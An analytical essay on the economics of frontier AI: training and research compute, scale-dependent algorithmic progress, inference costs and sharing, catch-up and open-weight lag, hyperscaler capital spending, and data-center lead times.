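Performing 10²⁶ operations costs $140 million to $280 million at the rental prices and utilization that Denain and Wu used. That is less than 1% of what Anthropic now spends on compute and infrastructure in a year. This spending has grown fourfold a year, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, so most of the increase has gone to something other than the final training runs of these models.

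But the growth rate of training compute can't be inferred from a ceiling for one year, and outsiders can't check Kaplan's claim because Anthropic hasn't published the figures for each model. Comparisons between individual models give the claim some support. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Yet GPT-5 scores 0.56 higher on Ho and colleagues' capability scale, about as much as the frontier normally gains in a year.

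Much of the recent improvement has come after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The model's prediction error is called its loss. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards success. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3.

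But reinforcement learning also takes compute, sometimes a lot, so an unchanged pretraining loss doesn't mean the improvement took no extra compute. GPT-5 is better evidence because OpenAI used less compute to train it overall.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some of the gains that seem to come from better methods may come from more compute. Ho and others had earlier estimated that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines where this gain came from.

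Researchers started with a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and replaced its modern components one at a time with older ones. After each change, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most components made less than a twofold difference. An LSTM, the design that preceded the Transformer, needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer, less than the 21.7 times they would have got by multiplying the separate gains.

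The picture changed when they trained both designs at several sizes. The Transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a better one, because its loss fell faster as compute grew. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls in proportion to C^(−p) for the old design and C^(−q) for the new one, where C is now compute. The efficiency gain then grows in proportion to

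C^(1 − p/q)

If p is 0.08 and q is 0.10, the gain grows as C^0.2, so a thousandfold increase in compute makes the gain about four times as large, even if no one invents anything new.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical figure for notable models in 2023. At that scale, switching to Transformers cut the computation needed by a factor of 352. Balancing model size and training data better cut it by another factor of 3.7, and everything else they examined cut it by a factor of 2.6. Together, these gains multiply to about 3,360. The first two depend on scale and account for 88% of the total when measured in logarithms.

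The measured rate of progress therefore depends on which older method is used as the baseline. A developer that adopted Transformers in 2018 and then only bought more chips would have become more efficient every year relative to an LSTM, but would have made no progress relative to its own 2018 methods.

Gundlach and colleagues trained their LSTMs with fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, so the extrapolation is very long. Their study also ends in 2023 and includes no experiments on data or reinforcement learning, so it explains the 2010s better than the past two years. Epoch AI notes that capabilities recently improved without much growth in training compute, and suspects that better data explains this more easily than gains that depend on scale do.

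Progress at small scale seems to have been slower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* considers nanochat, a program that trains a model as good as OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 for $73, when the original cost about $43,000. The post attributes a factor of about 6 to cheaper hardware, 8 to better data, 5 to better learning algorithms and 2.5 to software that uses the chips more efficiently. Without the hardware factor, that is a hundredfold improvement in seven years, or 1.9-fold a year. Sixfold a year would have produced a 280,000-fold improvement. The breakdown is a rough guess, and matching an old model is catch-up progress rather than progress at the frontier. But the gap between the two rates is so large that either efficiency has recently improved much faster than it used to, or the gains are much bigger for large models.

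Over short periods, scale distorts the estimates less. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model, so efficiency appears to have risen 3.3-fold. If the company retrained the new model with only 10²⁵ operations, the old methods might need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match it, a 2.5-fold gain. Most of the gain remains because compute only tripled. If compute grew 4.1-fold a year for a decade, it would increase more than a millionfold, and the distortion could be enormous.

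Ho and colleagues assumed that efficiency gains are the same at every scale, because they lacked the data to test this. Their sixfold figure is probably somewhat too high as a measure of new ideas, but because it covers only a few years, the error is probably much smaller than the factor that separates the estimates for 2012 to 2023.

### Can researchers replace compute?

Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Better methods could still account for most of the progress, because researchers need compute to run the experiments that lead to them. Final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. A developer whose gains all came from new methods would still have to buy a lot of compute, unless better researchers, or more of them, could manage with fewer experiments.

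Economists describe how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. With equal weights on labor L and compute K, a standard formula for research output is

(½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The consequences are dramatic if AI makes research labor abundant.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Output after labor grows a hundredfold and compute stays the same |
|---|---|
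| 2 | 30 times as high |
| 1 | 10 times as high |
| 0.5 | 2 times as high |
| close to 0 | unchanged |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) provides the only direct estimates of how easily labor can replace compute in frontier AI research, and the estimates conflict. In the basic model, the two were strong substitutes. When the model allowed for the growing size of the experiments that frontier research requires, the elasticity of substitution fell to about zero, meaning that labor could barely replace compute. Neither result is secure, because there were few data on research compute and wages. The main uncertainty is whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments to make up for scarce compute, or must test ideas near full scale.

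People can also be the bottleneck. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites work by Jones that treats machines as an input to research alongside people. If the compute for running AI researchers grows much faster than the human workforce, each addition of compute helps less, because the tasks that still need people slow the rest. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks as AI improves, so this bottleneck can become less severe.

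In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. If AI did that 26% instantly and people spent the time they saved on the rest, research would go 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. Under the same assumptions, it could go ten times as fast if AI led 90% of the work. The 26% comes from ratings by Anthropic's own models and excludes Claude's help with work that people lead.

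METR found a larger effect in an 11-week examination of Anthropic's internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that growth in training compute doesn't explain the change and that METR tentatively attributes 80% of it to AI's help with research. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x, depending on the analysis, and is 1.4x if other companies' models are included. METR also found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but outsiders can't judge how strong that finding is because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

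Compute for experiments, as opposed to training, could account for part of the speedup. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

labor^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Doubling both labor and compute doubles the speed of progress, while doubling labor alone raises it by 46%. With compute fixed, a developer would need 3.5 times as much labor to go twice as fast. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would also buy them more compute, and calculates that AI then explains less than half of the acceleration. This correction is sensible, but it is based on Anthropic's incentives rather than on figures for its research compute.

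A simpler explanation is that Anthropic may have got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* observes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If this explanation is right, Anthropic's speedup is evidence that methods are important, but not that AI can do research.

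Even if AI systems replace human researchers, developers will still have to buy compute, because those systems run on the same kinds of chips as the experiments. A company that uses AI labor instead of hiring people is buying more of its progress with compute. According to a summary from Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argues that the need to divide work among large numbers of AI researchers and combine their results could also limit progress.

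### How well small experiments predict large runs

The size of a useful experiment largely determines how many a developer can afford. The $4.5 billion that OpenAI did not spend on final runs in 2024 would pay for 4,500 experiments at $1 million each. If an experiment had to be a tenth the size of a $400 million run to be informative, it would cost $40 million, and the same money would pay for only 112.

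Scaling laws let developers learn from small runs. A common form is

loss = E + A·C^(−q)

where E is the error that no amount of training can remove and A is a constant. A developer fits the curve to cheap runs and reads off the expected loss of an expensive one. In the small Transformers that Gundlach and colleagues trained, q was 0.093, so each tenfold increase in compute removed 19% of the loss above E.

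Small errors in the exponent matter more as the jump in compute gets larger. Similar experiments elsewhere have given exponents of up to 0.106. Suppose a developer fits 0.106 when the true value is 0.093. It would need about twice as much compute as it expected to reach a given loss when going from a $1 million experiment to a $400 million run. For a 100,000-fold jump, it would need four times as much as expected.

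This kind of mistake happened in 2020, when Kaplan, McCandlish and others published scaling laws that led developers to make models too large for the amount of training data. The error came partly from using small models, and nobody corrected it until 2022. By 2023 the correction reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7, according to Gundlach and colleagues.

Loss is also easier to predict than usefulness. Kaplan writes that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but by design it does not cover reinforcement learning. According to Radar Digital, METR estimates that OpenAI's loss has been falling four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, with no comparable acceleration in measures of capability.

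Some ideas fail only when developers scale them up. Epoch AI reports that a researcher who worked on GPT-4.5 said many innovations look good in small models but not in large ones. An idea can also fail in small models and work in large ones. Training a model as weak as GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time, so a developer that tested the idea only on small models might have abandoned it.

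Aircraft engineers use small models too, and wind tunnels predict lift and drag quite well. But a tenth-scale model in the same air at the same speed has only a tenth of the full aircraft's Reynolds number, which governs how air flows close to the surface, so engineers must correct for the difference. They also can't learn from the model how the finished structure will vibrate, heat up and wear out. Reactor builders, similarly, find many faults only after connecting thousands of parts at full size. A small AI experiment uses the same kind of chips and much of the same software as the final training run, so fewer problems should appear for the first time at full scale.

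A full-scale failure also costs less in AI than in aircraft or reactors, because the developer keeps its chips. But AI's advantage over those industries would shrink if the most valuable new methods looked unpromising in small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues warn that developers would then need near-frontier training runs to discover improvements as well as to use them, so a limit on spending would slow both discovery and use.

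## Once a model exists, how cheaply can it be run and matched?

A limit on frontier spending need not make existing models more expensive to use, because a developer pays for a model's development only once. The average cost of a use is

F/N + c

where F is the development cost, N is the number of times people use the model before something replaces it, and c is the marginal cost of inference. Suppose F is $4 billion, roughly the research compute that goes with the largest known training run if OpenAI's 2024 ratio still holds, and that answering a request costs 1 cent.

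| Uses of the model (N) | Development cost per use (F/N) | Total cost per use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $4,000 | $4,000.01 |
| 1 billion | $4 | $4.01 |
| 100 billion | 4 cents | 5 cents |
| 400 billion | 1 cent | 2 cents |
| 10 trillion | 0.04 cents | 1.04 cents |

Development and inference cost the same per request when N = F/c, which here is 400 billion requests. A billion people making twenty requests a week would reach that total in twenty weeks. A developer with ten million such users would need 38 years, and its model would be obsolete long before then.

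The condition N = F/c is equivalent to cN = F, so development is no longer the larger part of the cost per use once a developer has spent more on inference than on making the model. Longer tasks need fewer uses to reach that point. At $10 of inference per task, it takes 400 million tasks.

Users don't necessarily pay F/N. Once a developer has spent the $4 billion on development, any price above c is better than no sale, so competition can push prices below average cost for as long as investors tolerate the losses.

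### Sharing the hardware

A customer can buy a single answer for a fraction of a cent, but the hardware that produces it costs millions. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example in which many users share a rack of 72 Nvidia chips, which costs about $3 million. The rack runs Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Each request has 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of input and 1,000 of output.

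To produce each new token, the chips have to read the model's parameters, 500 gigabytes of them, from memory. One reading can serve everyone on the rack. With a hundred or more users, the time in milliseconds to answer B requests together is roughly the larger of

869 + 0.5B and 1.5B

The first expression is the time spent moving data and the second is the time spent computing. A rack produces about 109,000 output tokens a second with 100 users and about 667,000 with 869 users, so each token costs about a sixth as much with 869. Beyond 869 users, the chips are computing all the time, and additional users only make everyone wait longer.

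Real systems are slower. Epoch AI calibrated the model against 111 benchmark runs, allowed for a common technique that drafts several tokens at once, and estimated about 400,000 tokens a second. If a one-gigawatt site costs $8.5 billion a year, one rack's share is about $860,000 a year, or 2.7 cents a second. A 1,000-token answer then costs less than a hundredth of a cent. This assumes the rack is always full and leaves out profit and staff.

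A company that runs a large model only for its own hundred employees would pay far more per answer than a provider that shares the model among thousands of customers, so large providers have an advantage even when anyone can download the model. Smaller models partly remove that advantage. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, as of August 2025, models that fit on a consumer graphics chip trailed the frontier's performance by a year or less.

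### The price of a given capability

The price of reaching a fixed level of performance is falling fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. Over three years, the price fell by an average of 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

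Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for games. The decline slowed over time, from 75-fold a year when a model had just reached a score to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competitors and better technology bring the price down.

They calculate that the price of AI performance has fallen six times as fast as the price of compute, 18 times as fast as the price of lithium batteries, and 54 times as fast as the price of electricity fell in the century to 1973. If these multiples compare rates on a logarithmic scale, as the figure for compute implies, battery prices fell by about 13% a year and electricity prices by about 5%.

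Nils Lehr objected in a comment on the article that prices can fall faster than costs if investors pay part of the bill. But subsidies can explain only a little of the decline. A 13-fold yearly fall compounds to about 2,200-fold over three years. If a developer broke even at the start and now charges half of what inference costs, the subsidy accounts for a factor of two. In separate work from 2025, Gundlach and others found a slower decline of five- to tenfold a year. They attributed about threefold a year to better algorithms, after allowing for competition and cheaper hardware.

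A more serious problem is that reaching a benchmark score is only part of finishing a job. Another commenter argued that the price of open-ended work also includes retries, checks and a person's approval, so it should fall much more slowly. Suppose a task costs $5 in inference and $5 in human review. A 13-fold fall in the price of inference lowers the total from $10 to $5.38, and a second 13-fold fall lowers it only to $5.03.

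### Longer tasks and larger bills

Total spending is rising even as each answer gets cheaper, because people give models longer tasks. A model working as an agent takes a step, such as running a program, then reads the result and decides what to do next. It repeats this cycle 20 to 100 times per task, according to Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a talk.

The work grows faster than the number of turns, because the model has to take account of everything that came before. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens and the model rereads the whole record every time, a task of 50 turns takes

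2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2.55 million

tokens of input, which is 1,275 times as many as a single turn. Providers avoid most of the repeated computation by storing intermediate results, and they charge less for input they have already processed. But the stored results take up scarce memory. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that long conversations strain the chips' fastest memory, so providers have to move some of the data to slower kinds.

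Long inputs therefore reduce how much output the same hardware can produce. In Epoch AI's model, the Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could together produce 20 billion output tokens a second for requests with 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million for requests with 128,000. An answer of the same length takes forty times as much hardware with the longer input.

The bills can be large. Apple reportedly lets some of its software engineers use up to $300 worth of tokens a day. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, values the tokens that OpenAI's researchers use at the prices customers pay. Use that doubled every month would grow 4,096-fold in a year, so that pace can't last long. But even with slower growth, spending can rise while prices fall. If the price of a unit of work falls 13-fold in a year and people buy 26 times as much, spending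 doubles.

Demand also seems to be growing faster than supply. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. The speed of a large model often depends more on how quickly chips can move data than on how quickly they can calculate, so new chips can improve inference by more than their computing speed suggests.

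Epoch AI had earlier estimated that capacity for a fixed model grows 3.4-fold a year and that demand for tokens grows about tenfold. Even if capacity grew at the 4.6-fold rate, tenfold growth in demand would double the ratio of demand to capacity every year. But the evidence on demand is weak. It comes partly from counts of the tokens that Google and other providers process, without data on model size, so many of the extra tokens may come from small, cheap models.

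If the shortage is real, the price of using the largest models could rise while the price of last year's capabilities keeps falling. Epoch AI expects ordinary users to move to smaller models and companies to reserve the largest for valuable work such as programming. Anthropic has already reduced its customers' usage limits at busy times.

The shortage would be relative to very ambitious uses. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate that the chips produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's best models, or billions on cheaper ones. Memory production limits that number, and slow data center construction could delay reaching it.

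### Catch-up progress

Developers can also match an existing model for much less than its maker spent on training. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability someone else has already reached. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that this compute falls 16- to 60-fold a year, compared with Ho and colleagues' central estimate of sixfold for efficiency at the frontier.

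The method is simple:

1. Choose a score on the Artificial Analysis index, which averages ten benchmarks.
2. List the models that reached the score with less training compute than any model before them.
3. Fit a line to the logarithm of their training compute against their release dates.
4. Repeat for other scores and combine the slopes.

The median slope implies a 16-fold fall each year, and an average weighted by the author's judgment implies 57-fold, which the title rounds to 60. At those rates, matching a $400 million training run a year later would cost $25 million or $7 million, even if hardware got no cheaper.

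The results for individual scores range from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year. One critic objected that two inefficient models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, heavily influenced the estimate. Their makers were widely thought to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for weaker methods. A developer that later matches such a model with ordinary methods seems to have made great progress, but much of the difference comes from the first developer's waste. For example, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a week after Grok 3, and it reached the same level on the index with far less estimated compute. A week is too short for AI methods to have improved tenfold.

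The author removed both models and repeated the analysis. The median stayed at 16-fold, the weighted average fell to 44-fold, and the critic withdrew the claim that these two models explained the result. The critic still thought the method unreliable, and the very wide spread between scores supports that view. The median is the better guide because a few extreme slopes hardly affect it. The author's forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

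Other problems probably make the estimate too high. Developers of newer models may have tuned them to the benchmarks or trained them on data that included the questions. Newer models also reason at length before answering, which improves their scores with little extra training compute but makes each answer more expensive.

Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba illustrate the last problem. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. The newer model costs about as much per token but uses many more tokens, so it is more expensive to run.

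Followers can therefore reduce the development cost, F, while increasing the cost per answer, c. Suppose a leader spends $4 billion on development and 1 cent per answer, and a follower spends $400 million and 1.5 cents. The follower's average cost is lower up to 720 billion answers, after which the leader's is lower. A small provider would prefer the follower's model, but a company with a billion users might not.

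### How far open-weight models trail

Anyone can run an open-weight model without paying for its development, so the time open-weight models take to match the frontier shows how long the fixed cost of developing a frontier model keeps others out. Epoch AI has measured this delay in several ways. *How far behind is open-source AI?* instead uses the Artificial Analysis index, and compares each leading open-weight model with the first proprietary model to reach the same score.

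| What the comparison measures | Date | How far open-weight models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, in *How far behind is open-source AI?* | 2026 | 2 to 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI's general index of capabilities | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

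General indexes show shorter delays than tests of specific skills, perhaps partly because developers know which benchmarks the public indexes include. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a delay of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Private questions are harder to train for, so the longer delay is probably closer to what users would notice on unfamiliar work.

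The size of the gap also depends heavily on which model is compared. In that comparison, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. On the Artificial Analysis index, the gap was widest, at nearly ten months, for DeepSeek's V3, which came out a month before R1.

A six-month delay is short for leaders who spend tens of billions of dollars a year, but it doesn't necessarily ruin them, because they cut their own prices too. If prices fall 13-fold a year, a capability costs about 28% of its original price after six months. A customer satisfied with that capability can buy a cheap model from OpenAI instead of downloading an open one. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, gives this as a reason to think that open-weight models threaten the leaders less than they appear to.

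Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, describes a similar division of the market, in which open-weight models sharply reduce the cost of tasks AI can already do, while the best proprietary models keep making more valuable tasks possible. It counts four substantial providers of proprietary models and many more makers of open ones.

The delay also matters for dangerous capabilities, because nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. An attacker with such a model pays only for inference. In an October 2026 test, Epoch AI used the open-weight model GLM 5.3 to attack six versions of Firefox. The model worked backward from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users, and built working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

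### What followers save

A leader has to pay for ideas that fail. If it tests ten ideas at $40 million each and one works, the improvement has cost $400 million. A competitor that learns which one worked can copy it for $40 million. Even a competitor that knows only that the result is possible can invest with more confidence, and it may learn the rest from published papers or by hiring the leader's staff.

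Followers can also learn directly from a leader's model through distillation. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects its answers, and trains a smaller model to produce similar ones. Those answers would have been expensive to write by hand or discover by trial and error. The estimate of catch-up progress includes these savings.

According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek's R1 rivaled OpenAI's o1 at one thirtieth of the cost. MiniMax and Z.ai also had far smaller research budgets than OpenAI, but they spent most of the money on work other than final training runs, so they did much more than copy existing methods.

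Leading developers can make imitation harder by limiting access to their models or by keeping the best ones private. Anthropic reportedly blocked OpenAI's staff from using Claude. But a developer gives up sales by keeping its best model private, and if it sells access, competitors may train on the model's answers.

Followers can imitate quickly only because leaders pay to develop new models first. If the leaders stopped advancing, open-weight models might soon close the gap, but their developers would then have to find the next improvements themselves. Followers' falling costs are therefore poor evidence of how fast the frontier could advance without heavy spending.

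### Access and adoption

Hundreds of millions of people could start using AI quickly because they needed only a phone or a computer. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the share of people who use AI nearly every day has more than doubled.

People use AI very unevenly. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, according to a report that Epoch AI cites, or about 24 million per person per day. Exponential View estimates that all providers together process 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or around 53,000 a day for each person on Earth. The average Meta employee therefore used about 450 times the world average. Many of those tokens may have accomplished little, but the comparison shows how much further use could grow without any new capability.

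A large number of users also doesn't mean that organizations have changed how they work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the pace of AI's effects on society will depend more on human and organizational change than on progress in capabilities. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so their argument doesn't depend on a technical slowdown.

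Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. Suppose discovery takes four years and trials take eight. If AI cuts discovery to six months, a drug arrives after eight and a half years instead of twelve, and an even cheaper model would hardly shorten the wait further. They treat this delay as a reason to ask how institutions could test drugs faster, rather than as a permanent limit.

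Their article sets out a research program and doesn't measure how long organizations take to adapt. History gives it some support, since even digital technologies have typically taken well over a decade to spread. AI is spreading faster in software development. In a mid-2025 Stack Overflow survey, 47% of programmers already used AI every day. Programmers can often test an AI's work in minutes, and many can start using that work without waiting for a regulator. Adoption will probably be slower where checking takes years or mistakes can kill people, regardless of what inference costs.

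### Compared with air travel and chips

Air travel shows that a technology can spread widely even when two companies make most of the equipment. If a new airliner costs $20 billion to develop, and its maker sells a thousand that each carry four million passengers over their lifetime, development adds only $5 to the cost of each journey. Passengers share an aircraft, much as users share a rack of chips, so no passenger has to raise the money for a whole one.

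But the other costs of a flight don't fall the way inference costs do. Every journey needs fuel, crew and a seat, and fares have fallen far more slowly than AI prices. A new company also couldn't match Boeing's latest airliner a year later for a sixteenth of the development cost. Even if it knew which design worked, it would still have to set up production and prove that its own aircraft was safe.

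Chips are a closer match for the way AI spreads. A handful of companies make the most advanced ones, but people all over the world use them, and a given amount of computing keeps getting cheaper. Imitation is harder in chipmaking than in AI, though, because a company that wants to match TSMC needs a factory costing billions of dollars as well as the right methods, while an AI developer can rent chips for a few months.

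Someone who has bought a chip or downloaded a model can keep using it whatever the maker does, whereas an airline can cancel a route and an AI company can close an account. But running a large model for millions of people still takes many racks of chips, which are very unevenly distributed. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. A Chinese company can download an American open-weight model in hours, but it may wait years for enough chips to serve everyone who wants to use it.

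## Can spending keep growing, and what would a slowdown do to AI timelines?

Spending on AI is still growing quickly, but the biggest spenders now invest nearly all the cash their businesses generate. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the latest forecasts of 2026 capital expenditure from Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta, and gets a total of $720 billion to $740 billion, up from about $640 billion in January. The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027.

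The four companies' combined free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capital expenditure, fell to $62 billion in the year to September 2026, from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta.

Even a very profitable company can run short of cash. Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, reports that Alphabet earned $26.2 billion in the third quarter and that its cloud revenue doubled to $31 billion. But it also invested $51.4 billion, 121% of its operating cash flow, which left free cash flow of −$9.1 billion. Profits look healthier than cash flow because accountants spread the cost of a server over about six years, while the company pays for it at once. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, reports that Alphabet sold $12.4 billion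 of stock and $28.7 billion of notes. Part of the shortfall was temporary, since Alphabet also paid a European fine and bought inventory for AI systems it plans to sell.

Raising the four companies' spending from $730 billion to $1 trillion would take another $270 billion. Their free cash flow would cover less than a quarter of that, and the rest would have to come from growing income, loans or new shares. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) cites a London research firm's projection of a $600 billion gap. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors, "We can fund this plan." Outside investors are also paying for some of the construction. Meta will pay only 20% of the $41 billion cost of two data center projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will rent them once they open.

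### Will the income arrive?

Epoch AI's factors put the yearly cost of this investment at 24 cents per dollar for servers and networks and 13 cents per dollar for buildings. Alphabet puts about 65% of its technical investment into servers and networks. If the other companies do the same, the $730 billion invested in 2026 has to bring in about $147 billion a year, not counting electricity and staff. Four years of investment at that level would have to bring in almost $600 billion a year. Some of the money supports older businesses such as advertising and ordinary cloud computing, so AI doesn't have to earn all of it.

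AI developers' revenue is growing fast, though unevenly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at $9 billion at the start of 2026, $30 billion three months later and reportedly close to $45 billion by May. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to The Wall Street Journal. The Next Web reported that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute during the year, so it still depends on investors. Two flat months don't establish a trend, but a longer pause would make investors harder to find.

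Growth in chip sales has already slowed from its peak. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. There are signs of further slowing, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of Nvidia chips. The 2.5-fold rate is about what one would expect if spending grows 70% a year and computing per dollar grows 49% a year, since 1.7 × 1.49 is about 2.5.

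Comparisons with earlier investment booms rely on secondhand figures. The analyst Paul Kedrosky, cited in Advisor Perspectives (2025), estimated that AI investment was 1.2% of US GDP in 2025, compared with 1% for telecommunications at the peak of its boom and 6% for railroads in the late 1800s. By May 2026, Epoch AI expected AI capital expenditure to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during the year, about 3% of US GDP or almost 1% of the world's. According to the economics newsletter Apricitas, the AI boom is far larger than the Apollo program as a share of the economy.

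If the railroad figure is right, a country can put 6% of its output into one technology for a time. But if AI spending grew 70% a year, it would go from 3% of US GDP to 6% in about 16 months, ignoring GDP growth. The present growth rate therefore can't last many more years unless AI makes the whole economy grow much faster.

### How long developers can outgrow the industry

OpenAI and Anthropic have been expanding faster than the industry that supplies them by taking a larger share of its output. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of data center capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its computing power grew faster than its capacity, about fourfold a year, because newer chips are more efficient.

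Epoch AI illustrates the limit with a simple calculation. Suppose the two companies together use 20% of the world's AI compute, and theirs grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold. Their share after t years is

0.2 × (4/3)^t

which reaches 80% in a little under five years. If the world's compute grows only 2.5-fold a year, in line with the later estimate of chip sales, they reach 80% in about three years, or near the end of 2028. Google, Meta and others want chips too, so the room could run out sooner.

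After that, a developer's compute could grow only about as fast as the industry's. Epoch AI calculates that maintaining fourfold growth would then require capital expenditure to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Scarcity is already raising prices, with hourly chip rental prices up about 30% in the first months of 2026.

If spending stopped growing, computing capacity would still grow. Suppose companies have been buying 2.5 times as much computing each year, then hold their spending flat while a dollar buys 40% more computing each year. If no chips were retired, total installed computing would still grow by 84% in the first year, 64% in the second and 55% in the third. A funding limit would therefore slow AI over several years.

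### Waiting for the next data center

Money is only one constraint, because larger investments also take longer to complete. Lead time runs from the decision to invest until the new capacity or model is in use. Epoch AI estimated how lead time grows with the size of a developer's investment.

| Investment in compute | What the developer has to wait for | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
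| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data center | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data center or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | About 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new leading-edge chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to lead times. Investors are unlikely to risk a thousandfold expansion at once, so Epoch AI expects them to expand in steps and look at the returns from each before paying for the next. Because each decision waits on the results of the previous step, longer lead times delay every later one.

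In 2025 OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion in a little over five years, which is how Epoch AI gets a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030. Allowing for lead times moves the date to about 2035.

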